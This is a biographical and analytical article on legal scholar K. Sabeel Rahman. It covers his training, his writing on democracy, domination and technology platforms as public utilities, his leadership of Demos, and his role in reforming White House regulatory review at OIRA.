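# K. Sabeel Rahman: education, scholarship and public service

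## Who is K. Sabeel Rahman, and how was he trained?

K. Sabeel Rahman is an American legal scholar who teaches constitutional law, administrative law and courses on inequality at Cornell Law School. He writes mainly about democracy and economic power, and has also spent several years working outside the university. He ran Demos, a think tank and advocacy group that works on racial equity and voting rights, then joined the Biden administration, where he eventually led the White House office that reviews federal regulations. On his website, Rahman says he has also held fellowships at two other think tanks, served on New York City's rent board and co-founded the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of scholars who study how law creates and distributes economic power.

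He became president of Demos in September 2018 and started at the White House on 22 January 2021, according to Demos' *K. Sabeel Rahman Named Senior Counselor in the Biden Administration* (2021). The White House promoted him at the end of August 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *K. Sabeel Rahman Named to Key Regulatory Post in White House* (2022). Several of his earlier posts overlapped because he often held a fellowship or advisory role while studying or teaching.

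| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2005 | AB in Social Studies, Harvard College |
| 2005–07 | Rhodes Scholar at Oxford (MSc 2006, MSt 2007) |
| About 2010–11 | Analyst for a year at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), under Obama |
| 2012 | JD, Harvard Law School |
| 2013 | PhD, Harvard Department of Government |
| By 2012, to at least 2016 | Fellow, Roosevelt Institute |
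| 2014–15 | Special adviser on economic development, New York City |
| 2015–16 | Public member, New York City Rent Guidelines Board |
| By 2015 | Professor, Brooklyn Law School |
| 2016 | Fellow, New America |
| September 2018 – January 2021 | President, Demos |
| January 2021 – 2023 | OIRA: senior counselor, then associate administrator |
| Now | Professor, Cornell Law School |

Most of this work is about the administrative state, the federal agencies that write and enforce rules, pay benefits and run programmes under laws passed by Congress. Congress often sets a broad goal, such as safer banks, and leaves an agency to work out the detail. OIRA, a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget, reviews significant federal regulations before agencies issue them. An agency sends OIRA a draft rule with its supporting analysis, which for the largest rules includes a cost-benefit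 analysis (a comparison of expected costs and benefits, in money where possible). OIRA and other parts of government then examine both, a process called regulatory review. The office is little known outside Washington, but Bloomberg Law credited it with "tremendous power" over how agencies carry out a president's agenda.

Regulatory agencies matter to a scholar of democracy because their unelected officials write many of the rules that people have to obey. In an article from his time as a law student, Rahman asked how the agencies' authority and independence could fit with democratic legitimacy. In his account of the debate, defenders point to the minimum standards that agencies set and the expertise they bring to goals that Congress has chosen. Critics worry about capture, where a powerful interest group gets an agency to serve it instead of the public.

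Rahman is still working on the same question. In *The Next Progressive State*, Rahman (2025) condemned the second Trump administration's mass firings and defunding of programmes, but also argued that many agencies were already failing to meet urgent needs. Columbia Global Reports, the publisher of his newest book, *Remaking the State*, sums up his complaint about the older system by calling it an "expert-driven black box".

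### Degrees and dissertation

Rahman was interested in economic development before he turned to law. He was a Harvard senior in social studies, an interdisciplinary major, and editor of the *Harvard International Review* when he won a Rhodes Scholarship in November 2004. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Rhodes Scholars announced*) that specific programmes could address American poverty, but that poverty in poorer countries was "a systemic problem". According to The Daily Star's *Committed to PEOPLE'S RIGHT TO KNOW* (2005), he spent the summer of 2003 as a research assistant at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studying how South Korea's trade policy had affected its development. The next summer he went to BRAC, a very large development organisation in Bangladesh, to write a working paper on social capital and collective action.

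The New York City Mayor's Office's *De Blasio Administration Appoints Three Members to Rent Guidelines Board* also mentions the Federal Reserve job. It lists the bank among several bodies for which Rahman had "developed and consulted on economic and financial regulatory policy", though according to the earlier account the job was a summer research post he held as an undergraduate. The same list includes the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on voting and democratic reform. Rahman names the center among the organisations he has worked "at and with", but he gives no dates or job title.

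Rahman had planned to take an MPhil in development studies at Oxford, but he took two shorter degrees instead. He received an MSc in Economics for Development in 2006 and an MSt in Socio-Legal Studies, which looks at how law works in society, in 2007. He then returned to Harvard to study for a law degree and a doctorate together. A footnote to his law-school article lists the dates of both Oxford degrees, his law school class as 2012, and his expected doctorate as 2013.

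Harvard's Department of Government awarded Rahman's doctorate. Its formal subject was political science, and he worked in the branch called political theory. Marguerite Casey Foundation's *K. Sabeel Rahman* gives the subject as "government", while Rahman writes "political theory", and both are correct. The political philosopher Michael Sandel chaired his committee. His other advisers were Eric Beerbohm, Nancy Rosenblum and Jerry Frug, a specialist in local government law.

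Rahman's dissertation, *Governing the Economy* (2013), starts from the financial crisis of 2008. Americans, he wrote, had two stock answers to the question of who should govern a modern economy. They could trust free markets to correct themselves or hand the problem to neutral experts. He thought both answers appealed because they promise the public good without the corruption and quarrelling of ordinary politics.

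He rejects both, but the experts are his main target. His leading example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed in response to the crisis. It gave financial regulators more authority and resources, and created a council of their most senior officials to identify firms so big that their collapse could cause another crisis. Three years later the council was still struggling to find a formula. Rahman argues that this was because "how big is too big" was never a purely technical question. Someone has to decide whether to count only the damage to financial markets or also the jobs lost as a result. He sees this as a moral and political judgment that regulators are badly placed to make, however expert they are.

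He also argues that insulating regulators from politics doesn't keep industry from influencing them. Dodd-Frank also contained the Volcker rule, a ban on banks trading on their own account. While regulators were drafting the detailed rule, the industry lobbied for exceptions that in his view made it ineffective, and consumer groups had a much harder time being heard. He adds that before the crash, federal regulators had overruled Oakland and other cities that tried to curb predatory lending. His support for the Oakland example is weaker than it looks, because the case he cites is a decision of California's supreme court, which doesn't establish much about federal regulators.

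These examples rest on Rahman's view that people are free in a democracy insofar as they take part in governing themselves, with all the difficulty that involves. He argues that rule by markets and experts leaves people exposed to large firms, market forces that no one controls and officials who answer to no one, and denies them the chance to gain experience of governing. So he wants agencies that give citizens a real part in regulation, a bigger role for local government, and an economic debate that openly includes moral questions. He draws inspiration from the Populists and Progressives of a century ago, who treated the power of finance as a matter for mass politics. In a 2012 article, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *K. Sabeel Rahman*, he found that this outlook was fading by the time Congress debated the Glass-Steagall banking act of 1933, as talk of making concentrated power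 accountable gave way to talk of productive investment, conflicts of interest and speculation.

The hard part is getting from the diagnosis to the cure. The banks that weakened the Volcker rule were participating too, and they won because they were better at it. An agency that invites more participation may simply hear from more of the same people. Rahman takes the worry about capture seriously. He thinks it explains why faith in free markets has lasted, because a market where power is spread out has no single office to capture, and defenders of regulation who rely only on experts have no good reply. But he also has to show that involving citizens protects an agency from capture better than expertise does.

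The project became his first book. In early 2016 he still planned to call it *Governing the Economy*, but Oxford University Press published it as *Democracy Against Domination*. In his work, "domination" means being subject to power that one cannot hold to account, whether that power belongs to a government, a firm or a market.

### Early posts in policy

Rahman had worked in regulatory review before he joined the White House in 2021. The Fulcrum's *Biden taps second voting rights leader to join administration* called the move a homecoming because he had spent a year as an OIRA analyst in the Obama administration about a decade before. That would put the job around 2010 or 2011, in the middle of his Harvard studies. OIRA analysts do much of the work of closely reading draft rules and the economic case for them. The job gave Rahman a chance to learn how this is done, but there is little evidence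 that he changed anything there, since neither The Fulcrum nor his own biography connects him with any particular rule.

By March 2012 he was also a fellow of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that works on economic policy. In his dissertation, he thanks the institute's staff for chances to present his findings. That month he published "Is Participatory Rule-Making Possible?" in *The Nation*, arguing that giving people a direct voice in regulation would make agencies more responsive and give people a stake in the result. The Nation's *K. Sabeel Rahman* (2012) lists two later articles from his Roosevelt years, one on reviving Progressive-Era economics and one on how Oakland and other cities were trying to involve residents in development decisions.

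His fullest policy paper for the institute returns to the problem of capture. In *Rethinking Regulation*, Rahman (2016) rejected two familiar remedies, scrapping regulations and insulating regulators further, and proposed widening both participation and representation inside agencies. Representation goes some way towards answering the objection from the Volcker rule. An open invitation to comment favours whoever has the most lobbyists, but a weaker group with a guaranteed place has a voice without having to out-lobby anyone.

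In 2014 and 2015, Rahman gained some government experience as a special adviser on economic development in New York City, working with the office of the deputy mayor for housing and economic development while he held the Roosevelt fellowship. According to the Mayor's Office, he worked on homelessness, development aimed at particular neighbourhoods, and regulation of the "sharing economy", in which people buy services from one another through online platforms. In a 2016 article on the on-demand economy, he argued that the dispute over such platforms was really about updating regulatory tools for a changed kind of capitalism. It is harder to trace what the city did with his advice.

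In March 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed Rahman to the Rent Guidelines Board, which decides each year how much landlords may raise the rent on roughly one million rent-stabilised apartments. The board uses staff research and public hearings, where owners, tenants, advocacy groups and industry experts testify, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Professor David Reiss Named to NYC Rent Guidelines Board* (2017). The mayor picks all nine members. Two represent landlords, two represent tenants and five represent the general public, according to The Real Deal's *De Blasio appoints new chair landlord rep to Rent Guidelines Board* (2016). Rahman took one of the public seats, which go to people with experience in housing, finance or economics.

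Few posts could be closer to his academic subject. The board studies data, but no formula can settle how to divide the cost of housing between owners and tenants, and the law gives each side a fixed number of seats. One obvious weakness is that the mayor chooses every member. The Real Deal's *Mayor appoints Forest City exec to Rent Guidelines Board* (2015) took the March appointments to mean that de Blasio now had full control. The previous year's vote is a reason to doubt that. De Blasio had asked for a rent freeze, but two of his own appointees joined the majority in voting for increases of 1 percent on one-year leases and 2.75 percent on two-year leases, The Habitat Group reported. Rahman served into 2016. His website still lists him as a board member, but by March 2017 the mayor was thanking him as a former member.

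Alongside the city work, he was design director of the Gettysburg Project from 2013 to 2016. The project brought community organisers, academics and funders together to find better ways of getting people involved in civic life. This was a different problem from designing agencies, because people get little from a seat at a hearing until someone has built an organisation to support them.

That became his subject at New America, a Washington think tank that made him a fellow in its class of 2016. He planned a book on why civic power and democratic participation matter for long-term economic inequality, with material on finance, urban development and gig work, according to the Association of American Rhodes Scholars' *K. Sabeel Rahman named 2016 class of New America Fellows*. New America first published a report, "Building Civic Capacity in an Era of Democratic Crisis" (2017), which he wrote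 with the political scientist Hollie Russon Gilman. They described widening inequality, worsening racial and ethnic tension, and political institutions that could no longer manage disputes or solve problems, and suggested some routes to renewal. They later wrote *Civic Power* (2019), the closest of his published books to the one he had proposed.

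## What did he do at Brooklyn Law School and at Demos?

Rahman was on the faculty of Brooklyn Law School when he published his first two books and his main articles on technology companies. *BLS LawNotes Spring 2014* (2014) introduced him as one of the school's newest professors, but InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of left-leaning groups, dates the job to 2015. The school may have hired him a year before he started teaching, since he was advising New York City in 2014 and 2015. He taught constitutional law, administrative law and a course called Law and Inequality, and was a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in 2017.

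When Demos made him president in 2018, he took leave from Brooklyn Law School but stayed on the faculty, according to the school's *Brooklyn Law Notes* (2018). Some of his work from the next two years is therefore hard to assign to one job or the other.

### Democracy Against Domination

Rahman's first book came out around the turn of 2017. In it, he keeps his dissertation's case against rule by markets and experts and adds a history meant to show that Americans once had another option. Jedidiah Kroncke reviewed the book for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work. According to his review, *Recovering and Revitalizing Economic Citizenship in American Law* (Kroncke, 2018), the history begins in Omaha in 1892, at the national convention of the People's Party, also known as the Populists.

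Rahman builds his idea of domination from two thinkers of the following decades. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, worried about concentrated private power over individual citizens, such as a railway's power over a farmer who can ship grain on no other line. Rahman calls this "dyadic" domination, because one party holds power over another. The philosopher John Dewey was more concerned with how institutions and habits combine to limit what people can do, even when nobody intends it. Rahman calls this "structural" domination. A worker who loses a job in a slump may have no particular boss or bank to blame, so breaking up a monopoly wouldn't help much.

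Rahman then explains why reformers stopped talking this way. He thinks defenders of free markets had a serious argument because they combined a moral account of freedom with sharp criticism of how governments behave. New Deal reformers answered by stressing their technical skill, arguing that experts would correct market failures at a safe distance from politics. Rahman calls this outlook "managerialism" and thinks it turned inequality into a technical problem.

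Rahman also thinks relying on experts left regulation easy to attack. Kevin Carty set out this argument in *Power to the People* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Officials who deal with the same companies year after year start to think like them. And if the purpose of regulation is an efficient market, a conservative only has to argue that an unregulated market would be more efficient. On Rahman's account, Ronald Reagan and his intellectual allies made that argument. Rahman had hoped that the Obama administration would return to the older ideas after the 2008 crisis, and was disappointed when it turned to the experts again.

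As an alternative, Rahman proposes that government put simple limits on what powerful firms may do, because clear rules need less supervision and give lobbyists fewer openings. He would also treat some financial firms as public utilities. The second part of his proposal would give citizens a role inside government agencies. Officials might assemble a "citizen jury", give its members information on a policy question and ask them to debate it and draft guidelines. Agencies could also appoint advocates to speak for groups such as farmers or veterans.

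One of his model rules is the Volcker rule, an awkward choice because his dissertation complained about it. A rule can look simple in a statute, but someone still has to define when a bank is trading on its own account, and lobbyists try to influence that definition too. Clear limits may well reduce the industry's influence over day-to-day supervision, but the industry can still influence how the rules are drafted.

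The American Political Science Association gave the book its 2018 Robert A. Dahl Award, a $750 prize for work on democracy by an academic without tenure. The committee made two awards that year, the other to Paul Kenny for a study of populism in India and elsewhere in Asia.

Carty liked the book too, but thought Rahman had drawn the line between managers and populists too sharply. The New Deal Congress also passed laws to protect small shops from big chains, and the Glass-Steagall Act combined expert agencies with a simple ban. He pointed out that people need trained specialists to judge the safety of drugs or work out why a plane crashed. Citizens can also be misled, especially when companies control the data a citizen jury would need.

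Carty's example from Arizona is the most damaging, because utility regulation is one of Rahman's own remedies. Voters there elect the commissioners who regulate utilities, and rival energy interests have spent heavily, often through undisclosed donations, to elect their candidates. Carty was working at New America, where Rahman had been a fellow, so he wasn't a hostile reader.

Rosalind Dixon raised a more basic problem in another Jotwell review, *A Newly Progressive Political Economy?* (2018). She asked how far domination extends, and whether all employees, including law professors, are dominated by their employers. If domination means arbitrary interference, she argued, competition for workers limits it, because an employer who imposes pointless restrictions has to pay more or lose staff. If it means inequality, almost everyone with a job suffers from it. She thought Rahman might also have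 human dignity in mind, which would give a third answer.

Dixon was also unsure how his approach would work in an emergency. Officials deciding whether to rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008 had no time to consult the public. She stressed, though, that Rahman wants citizens and experts to work together. By her account, he thinks the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau managed this for much of its early life.

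### Technology platforms as public utilities

Dixon's question matters in practice because a theory that finds domination in every workplace doesn't help a regulator decide where to start. Rahman used a narrower test in several articles from 2018 on what he called the "new utilities", though he may not have had her in mind.

In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018), Rahman uses three conditions to test whether a good or service counts as infrastructure, namely scale, necessity and vulnerability. A telephone network is worth more when it covers the whole country than when it covers one neighbourhood. People need it for many other things, from running a business to calling a doctor. If they can't do without it or replace it, they are vulnerable to whoever runs it. A firm that controls a service like this has infrastructural power. Rahman applies the idea to water in Flint,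 Michigan, as well as to banks and internet access.

Rahman's concern about corporations goes beyond their size. In *The New Octopus*, a 2018 article for *Logic* magazine, he revisited the dispute between Brandeis, who wanted to break up the great corporations, and Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted public officials to oversee them. Rahman reads it as a disagreement about how to hold corporate power to account. On this view, a company that behaves well can still be a threat if its good behaviour depends only on its executives' choices.

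*Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018) divides the power of platforms into three kinds. "Transmission" power comes from controlling how goods or information move, as Amazon does through its delivery system. "Gatekeeping" power comes from controlling access. A small change to Google's search results, for instance, can ruin a news site. "Scoring" power comes from rating and ranking people. Rahman's example is the credit bureaus, whose scores look neutral but reflect a long history of racial discrimination in wealth and lending.

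He brought these ideas to Congress on 1 October 2020, when he testified to a House antitrust subcommittee as president of Demos. His *Written testimony of K. Sabeel Rahman* (2020) uses Amazon's marketplace as an example. A small company selling kitchen scales there, for instance, would have to stay because most of its customers search on Amazon. Amazon controls the search results and the delivery system, and collects data on what people buy. It could bring out its own scales and list them above the small company's. The small company could then lose out even if its product were better, and it would have nobody to appeal to.

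Rahman's first remedy is structural. It would let Amazon run the marketplace or sell its own goods there, but not both. He cites Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) for this idea. Separation would remove the motive to favour one product, so nobody would have to check every search result. He rejects the common objection that breakups harm the economy, and argues that past ones, such as that of the telephone company AT&T, made room for the innovation that produced today's technology firms.

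Public utility regulation is a milder remedy. Amazon could keep selling its own scales, but it would have to treat other sellers fairly, as the law once required railways to carry everyone's freight. Shoppers could still buy the cheap own-brand product. But the regulator would have to tell a rigged ranking from one that reflects what shoppers want, and Amazon will always know more about its ranking than the regulator does. That sounds a lot like the expert supervision that Rahman distrusts.

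His last remedy is for government to provide the service itself, either alone or in competition with private firms. He mentions city-owned broadband and a public credit registry, though a public version of Amazon is harder to imagine.

Separation fits Rahman's theory best, but it needs stronger factual support than he gives in his testimony. Supermarkets also sell their own brands next to those of their suppliers, and few people call that domination. The difference must be that a supplier can go to another supermarket, while an Amazon seller has nowhere else to go. Some sellers are surely in that position, but how many is an empirical question, and Rahman asserts their dependence more than he measures it.

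He had also studied how such companies came about. In *The Rise of the Platform Business Model*, Rahman and Thelen (2019) argued that most accounts give too much credit to markets and technology. Rahman and Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT, traced the political forces behind the change from the large consolidated company of the twentieth century to the platform. They found that American institutions had helped the change along and made the resulting inequalities worse. This supports Rahman's larger case, because if political choices helped build the platforms, different choices could change them.

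*From Private Bads to Public Goods* (Rahman and Teachout, 2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, applied the utility idea to Facebook and Google. Rahman and Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, proposed banning targeted advertising for any company that runs essential infrastructure. They reasoned that a platform funded by targeted ads earns more by tracking its users closely and keeping them online, and that inflammatory material keeps people online. They compared this to a library funded by such ads, which would record every page people read and put the most outrageous books by the door. They argued that breaking up Facebook wouldn't be enough, since the smaller companies would have the same reasons to behave badly.

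Rahman and Teachout expected the companies to charge fees instead. Facebook was then making over $55 billion a year from about 2.2 billion users, or roughly $25 each, which they considered modest. But their ban would leave ordinary advertising legal, and a platform that sells ordinary ads also earns more when people stay longer. Fees would avoid that problem, but people who can't or won't pay would drop out of a service that is supposed to be open to everyone. Rahman and Teachout called the essay "a first stab". They left open which parts of a technology company should count as a utility, and said that free-speech objections needed more work.

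The idea is still being discussed. De Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, asks whether two European laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, amount to a form of public utilities regulation. In his view, their overall goal is to spread out the power of the big technology companies and govern it better. Rahman wants much the same, though this doesn't show that he influenced the Europeans.

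### The LPE Project and Civic Power

While at Brooklyn, Rahman also co-founded the Law and Political Economy Project, according to the Marguerite Casey Foundation. The project gave a home to the law and political economy (LPE) movement, whose members object to the way legal scholars separate economic questions from political ones. According to Kroncke, who considers *Democracy Against Domination* a leading example of this kind of work, they object because politics and the economy shape each other, so scholars who study them apart get the facts wrong and miss the moral stakes.

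Carty recalls that antitrust law, for example, once presumed a merger illegal if it gave a company 30 percent of its market. Robert Bork and other libertarian scholars changed the field's approach in the late 1970s. An economist might ask whether the change made markets more efficient, and an LPE scholar would also ask who gained power from it.

Rahman helped to write one of the main statements of the law and political economy (LPE) movement, *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), with Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Singh Grewal and Amy Kapczynski. They argued that scholars had come to judge fields such as contract and antitrust mainly by efficiency, while paying little attention to economic power in constitutional law. LPE was a joint effort from the start, so he deserves only a share of the credit for it.

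*Civic Power* (2019), his book with Hollie Russon Gilman, discusses organising, which his first book had covered only briefly. Rahman and Gilman argue that the threat to American democracy goes deeper than the 2016 election, to inequalities that concentrate economic and political power in a few hands. They look to both organising and institutional reform for an answer.

He was already moving in this direction in the autumn of 2016, when he discussed his first book at New America. *Only More Democracy Can Save Democracy* (New America, 2016) quotes him calling for investment in grassroots groups that stay active between elections and take part in the "often mundane tasks of daily governance". Such investment is a better reply to the Arizona example than any new type of hearing. A residents' group with its own staff can follow a utility commission for years and learn to challenge the company's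 figures, though it still has to raise the money and the company will usually have more.

### President of Demos

Rahman described Demos, based in New York, to Congress as a "think-and-do" tank, meaning it campaigns and brings lawsuits as well as publishing research. The board wanted someone who could do both. When Demos announced his appointment in 2018, its chair, Amelia Warren Tyagi, praised his writing on democracy and equity and his practical work with the organisation's partners and funders. Rashad Robinson, who ran the racial justice group Color Of Change and co-chaired the search, said the board had looked for new ideas, a grasp of policy and an ability to bring different people together. Rahman promised to develop "over-the-horizon" ideas.

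Much of Demos's legal work concerned voting rights. Its lawyers helped represent the campaign group Common Cause in a challenge to Indiana's plan to cancel voters' registrations, without first contacting them, when a database shared between states suggested they had moved. In August 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the plan, in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson*. The suit began in 2017, before Rahman arrived, so the credit belongs mainly to the lawyers and their clients.

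Demos did more work of this kind during the pandemic in 2020. *Biden Taps Second Voting Rights Leader* (2021), The Fulcrum's article on Rahman's departure, mentions efforts to get safety protections for Florida voters worried about Covid-19 and to protect Ohio voters when the state changed the timing of its primary. As president, Rahman was responsible for what the organisation took on, which is different from arguing the cases.

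It is harder to judge what Demos achieved on student debt and climate. The Knight Institute's biography of Rahman credits Demos with a "key role" in fighting voter suppression and in developing and popularising ideas ranging from climate justice to student debt relief. Biographies like this are meant to be flattering, and many other groups were pushing the same ideas. The biography is therefore weak evidence of how much difference Demos made, though it is good evidence of what Demos worked on.

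The public credit registry shows more clearly how he did the job. Amy Traub proposed it in a 2019 Demos policy brief. The following year Rahman cited her brief in congressional testimony and presented the registry as an example of public provision, one of his three remedies for infrastructural power. He supplied the theory that connected her proposal to Amazon and Google. Of his work from these years, the testimony and the essay with Teachout are most clearly his own.

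Rahman left Demos in January 2021 to become a senior counselor at OIRA. Joshua Fryday, who by then chaired the Demos board, wrote in an email that the organisation was "proud to share him with the nation". Brooklyn announced on 26 January that he was on leave again, this time to work in government. In Brooklyn Law School's *Professor K. Sabeel Rahman Appointed to Position with Biden Administration* (2021), Rahman said that the pandemic, economic inequality, climate change and racial inequity would require "a strong public policy response".

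## What did he do at OIRA, and what came of it?

Rahman joined OIRA in January 2021 and helped start rewriting how the White House reviews regulations. The administration published most of the new rules after he left, and President Trump revoked the main ones in 2025.

### How a rule gets through OIRA

Presidents tried to control what agencies produced long before OIRA existed. By 1942 the Bureau of the Budget was reviewing all proposed legislation and executive orders, according to Revesz's *Managing Regulatory Review* (2024). Congress created OIRA in 1980 to cut federal paperwork. A year later Ronald Reagan ordered most agencies to send OIRA their regulations before issuing them, as the Congressional Research Service's *President Biden Nominates OIRA Administrator* (2022) explains. In 1993 Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 limited review to "significant" rules, which are those that have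 large economic effects, may affect the federal budget, or raise new legal or policy questions.

Suppose the Department of Labor sends OIRA a draft safety standard for warehouses. OIRA has about 50 desk officers (Brugger, 2022, *White House zeroes in on regulatory review shop pick*), and one of them checks the draft and the department's analysis. OIRA also circulates the draft to the president's policy staff and other departments. Commerce might object that small warehouses can't afford the standard.

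Meanwhile, a union or a warehouse company can ask OIRA for a meeting to put its case. OIRA then tries to settle the disagreements. It can clear the rule, clear it with changes or return it to the department. A cleared draft goes out for public comment, and OIRA then reviews the final version. In *Rewiring Regulation* (2024), a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, Rahman estimated that each review might take 90 days or longer.

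OIRA can stop a rule. In 2011 its administrator, Cass Sunstein, blocked a new smog standard, to the dismay of environmentalists. But independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, including the agencies that wrote the Volcker rule, didn't have to submit their rules to OIRA. It therefore had little say over the kind of financial regulation Rahman's dissertation was about.

### His titles and dates

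Rahman had been an analyst at OIRA under Obama, but this time he held political posts. As senior counselor he ranked joint second among its political appointees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Puts Weight Behind Climate Pledge With Rules Office Pick*. Sharon Block, a labour expert, ranked above him. She was associate administrator from January 2021 and also acting administrator from April 2021 until 1 February 2022, according to MeriTalk's *Career OIRA Official Dominic Mancini Named Acting Director*. Dominic Mancini, a civil servant at OIRA since 2002, then took over.

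Rahman became associate administrator at the end of August 2022. Bloomberg Law called him the office's political head, but in September MeriTalk still called Mancini the acting administrator. According to Rahman's biographies, he was "delegated the duties of the administrator" at an unspecified date. Both reports could be right if the delegation came some weeks after his promotion. Alternatively, MeriTalk may have been repeating an old title, since Mancini had signed a memo in April as deputy administrator.

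The odd wording is probably due to a federal law, the Vacancies Reform Act, which limits how long anyone may be the acting holder of a post that needs Senate confirmation. When an acting administrator reached that limit in 2013, Mancini began to lead the office as deputy administrator, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Mancini 'Leads' OIRA as Deputy Administrator*. Rahman seems to have similarly done the administrator's work without the title.

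NYU Law's *Richard Revesz confirmed as head of the White House OMB's Office* reported that the Senate confirmed Revesz, a former dean of the law school, on 21 December 2022 and that he was due to start in January. Rahman therefore ran OIRA for about four months. Penguin Random House's biography of Rahman calls him head of the office "from 2022 to 23", which fits this better than his own website's description of his whole time there as "leading" OIRA.

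Rahman probably left OIRA in early 2023, though his biographies don't give the month. His post *Rewiring Regulatory Review*, dated 1 May 2023 on the LPE blog, identifies him as a "former" associate administrator. He wrote there that he had worked on the reforms during the administration's first two years, which ended in January 2023.

### What he worked on, and when it was finished

On his first day in office, Biden asked OIRA to rethink regulatory review. He kept the Clinton order and cost-benefit analysis, but wanted the process to take more account of inequality, human dignity and the environment. By his own account, Rahman launched the effort. In September 2022, the Congressional Research Service noted that OIRA still hadn't published guidance on carrying it out.

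| Date | Step | Rahman's position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Fast review of pandemic relief rules | Senior counselor |
| April 2022 | Guidance on paperwork for public benefits | Senior counselor |
| November 2022 | Public session on participation | Associate administrator |
| December 2022 | Further advice on paperwork | Associate administrator |
| April 2023 | Executive Order 14094 and draft Circular A-4 | Probably gone |
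| July 2023 | Guidance to agencies on participation | Gone |
| November 2023 | Final Circular A-4 | Gone |
| December 2023 | Guidance on outside meetings with OIRA | Gone |

In 2021 Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, which provided billions of dollars in pandemic aid. The White House gave OIRA reviewers two weeks or less to clear the rules for paying it out. Rahman thinks this fast review is a useful model for other urgent laws, but he admits that it took extra staff and meant less thorough review of complex choices.

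### Executive Order 14094

Biden signed Executive Order 14094 on 6 April 2023. It raised the threshold for the fullest kind of review from $100 million to $200 million in annual economic effects, and required OIRA to update the figure every three years in line with economic growth. In *Modernizing Regulatory Review*, an essay for The Regulatory Review (2023), Rahman argued that the old threshold had subjected more and more minor rules to that review because nobody had changed it since 1993. The American economy roughly quadrupled in dollar terms between 1993 and 2023, so doubling the threshold was fairly modest.

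A rule with effects of $150 million a year would no longer need the fullest analysis just because of its size. OIRA might still review it if it raised a new legal question. The change frees staff for bigger rules, but the public gets less information about the costs of the smaller ones.

The order also directed agencies to seek out the people a rule would affect, especially those government had often overlooked, before settling on a draft. It also called for OIRA to review how it ran its own meetings with outsiders.

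### Circular A-4 and the value of a dollar

Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should do a cost-benefit analysis. OIRA had last revised it in 2003. One important change was to the discount rate, which determines how much a future benefit is worth today. The old circular used rates of 3 and 7 percent. The April 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent, and the final version used 2 percent. A flood defence that prevents $1 million of damage in 50 years is worth about $34,000 today at 7 percent, $228,000 at 3 percent, $372,000 at 2 percent and $430,000 at 1.7 percent. Climate rules gain most from a lower rate because their costs come early and many of their benefits come late.

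The draft also let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. Rahman explains the idea by saying that $100 is worth less to a billionaire than to a working-class community. For example, a hypothetical clean-air rule might cost factory owners $120 million a year and save nearby residents $100 million a year in medical bills. An ordinary analysis would show a net cost of $20 million a year.

Now suppose the owners earn $200,000 a year on average and the residents $40,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can take $80,000 as a typical income and divide it by each group's income to get a weight. Each dollar then counts as 40 cents for the owners and $2 for the residents. The cost falls to $48 million and the benefit rises to $200 million, so the rule now has a net benefit of $152 million.

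The result depends heavily on who pays. If the factories pass the whole cost on to customers who also earn $40,000, the weighted cost is $240 million and the rule has a net loss of $40 million. So an agency has to know how much of a cost ends up in prices and wages, which is often hard to determine.

Economists have long objected to weighting on the broader ground that taxes and cash payments can usually help poorer people more cheaply than a clean-air rule can. One reply is that an agency can't raise taxes or send out cheques, and Congress may never compensate the people who lose from the agency's decision. Counting every dollar equally is also a choice about whose gains matter. But the weights are still open to dispute, and a small change in them could decide a close case. Rahman stressed that the weighting was optional.

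The weights fit awkwardly with Rahman's dissertation, in which he had criticised regulators for treating moral questions as technical ones. They expressed a moral judgment about rich and poor as a number that specialists would apply, though the new circular would at least require them to show it. Under the circular, benefits that agencies couldn't measure in money, such as dignity or civil rights, could also justify a rule, and agencies were asked to consider whether a rule would increase or reduce large firms' market power.

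Rahman didn't think better analysis would be enough. In *Rewiring Regulation* he wrote that people can overstate its influence, because agencies also respond to politics and to the risk that a court will strike down their rules. Some progressives wanted to go further. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform told Brugger in 2022, "We don't need better cost-benefit analysis", and said it was time to move on from it.

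### Equity and public participation

The administration's equity agenda extended well beyond OIRA. On his first day in office, Biden issued an executive order telling agencies to plan how to reduce barriers to government help, including those linked to race, disability and poverty. Just Security's biography of Rahman says he played a lead role in this work. The White House's Domestic Policy Council also helped lead it, so it is hard to say how much of the result was his.

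His part in the participation project is easier to see, because he signed the invitation to one of its first events. This was an online session on 17 November 2022 about how to give the public more say in regulations, according to an email that Patrice (2022) passed on in *OIRA workshop on 11/17 for 5th US NAP on Open Government*. Bergeson and Hutton (2023) reported in *OIRA Calls for Feedback on Recommendations to Encourage More Engagement* that hundreds of people took part.

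Some of them complained that agencies hold such sessions during working hours, when people with jobs may struggle to attend. This session was also held during working hours, from noon to one on a Thursday. Others doubted that agencies would change unless someone checked on them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Public Engagement in the Regulatory Process* (2023).

OIRA held four sessions, and Revesz was scheduled to open the one in March 2023. OIRA issued its guidance to agencies that July. In December it issued separate guidance on its own meetings with outsiders. Sam Berger, who had by then taken over Rahman's old post of associate administrator, announced this guidance in *Promoting Public Engagement in Regulatory Review Process* (Berger, 2023).

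Public comment can achieve only so much, however many people join in. An agency has to justify a rule from the law and the evidence, so a thousand identical letters may count for less than one that points out an error in the data. Rahman argues that agencies should ask people earlier, because they have often made the decisions that matter by the time a draft is open for comment. A warehouse worker may know nothing about cost-benefit analysis but can say which machines injure people, and that information is most useful before the agency starts writing.

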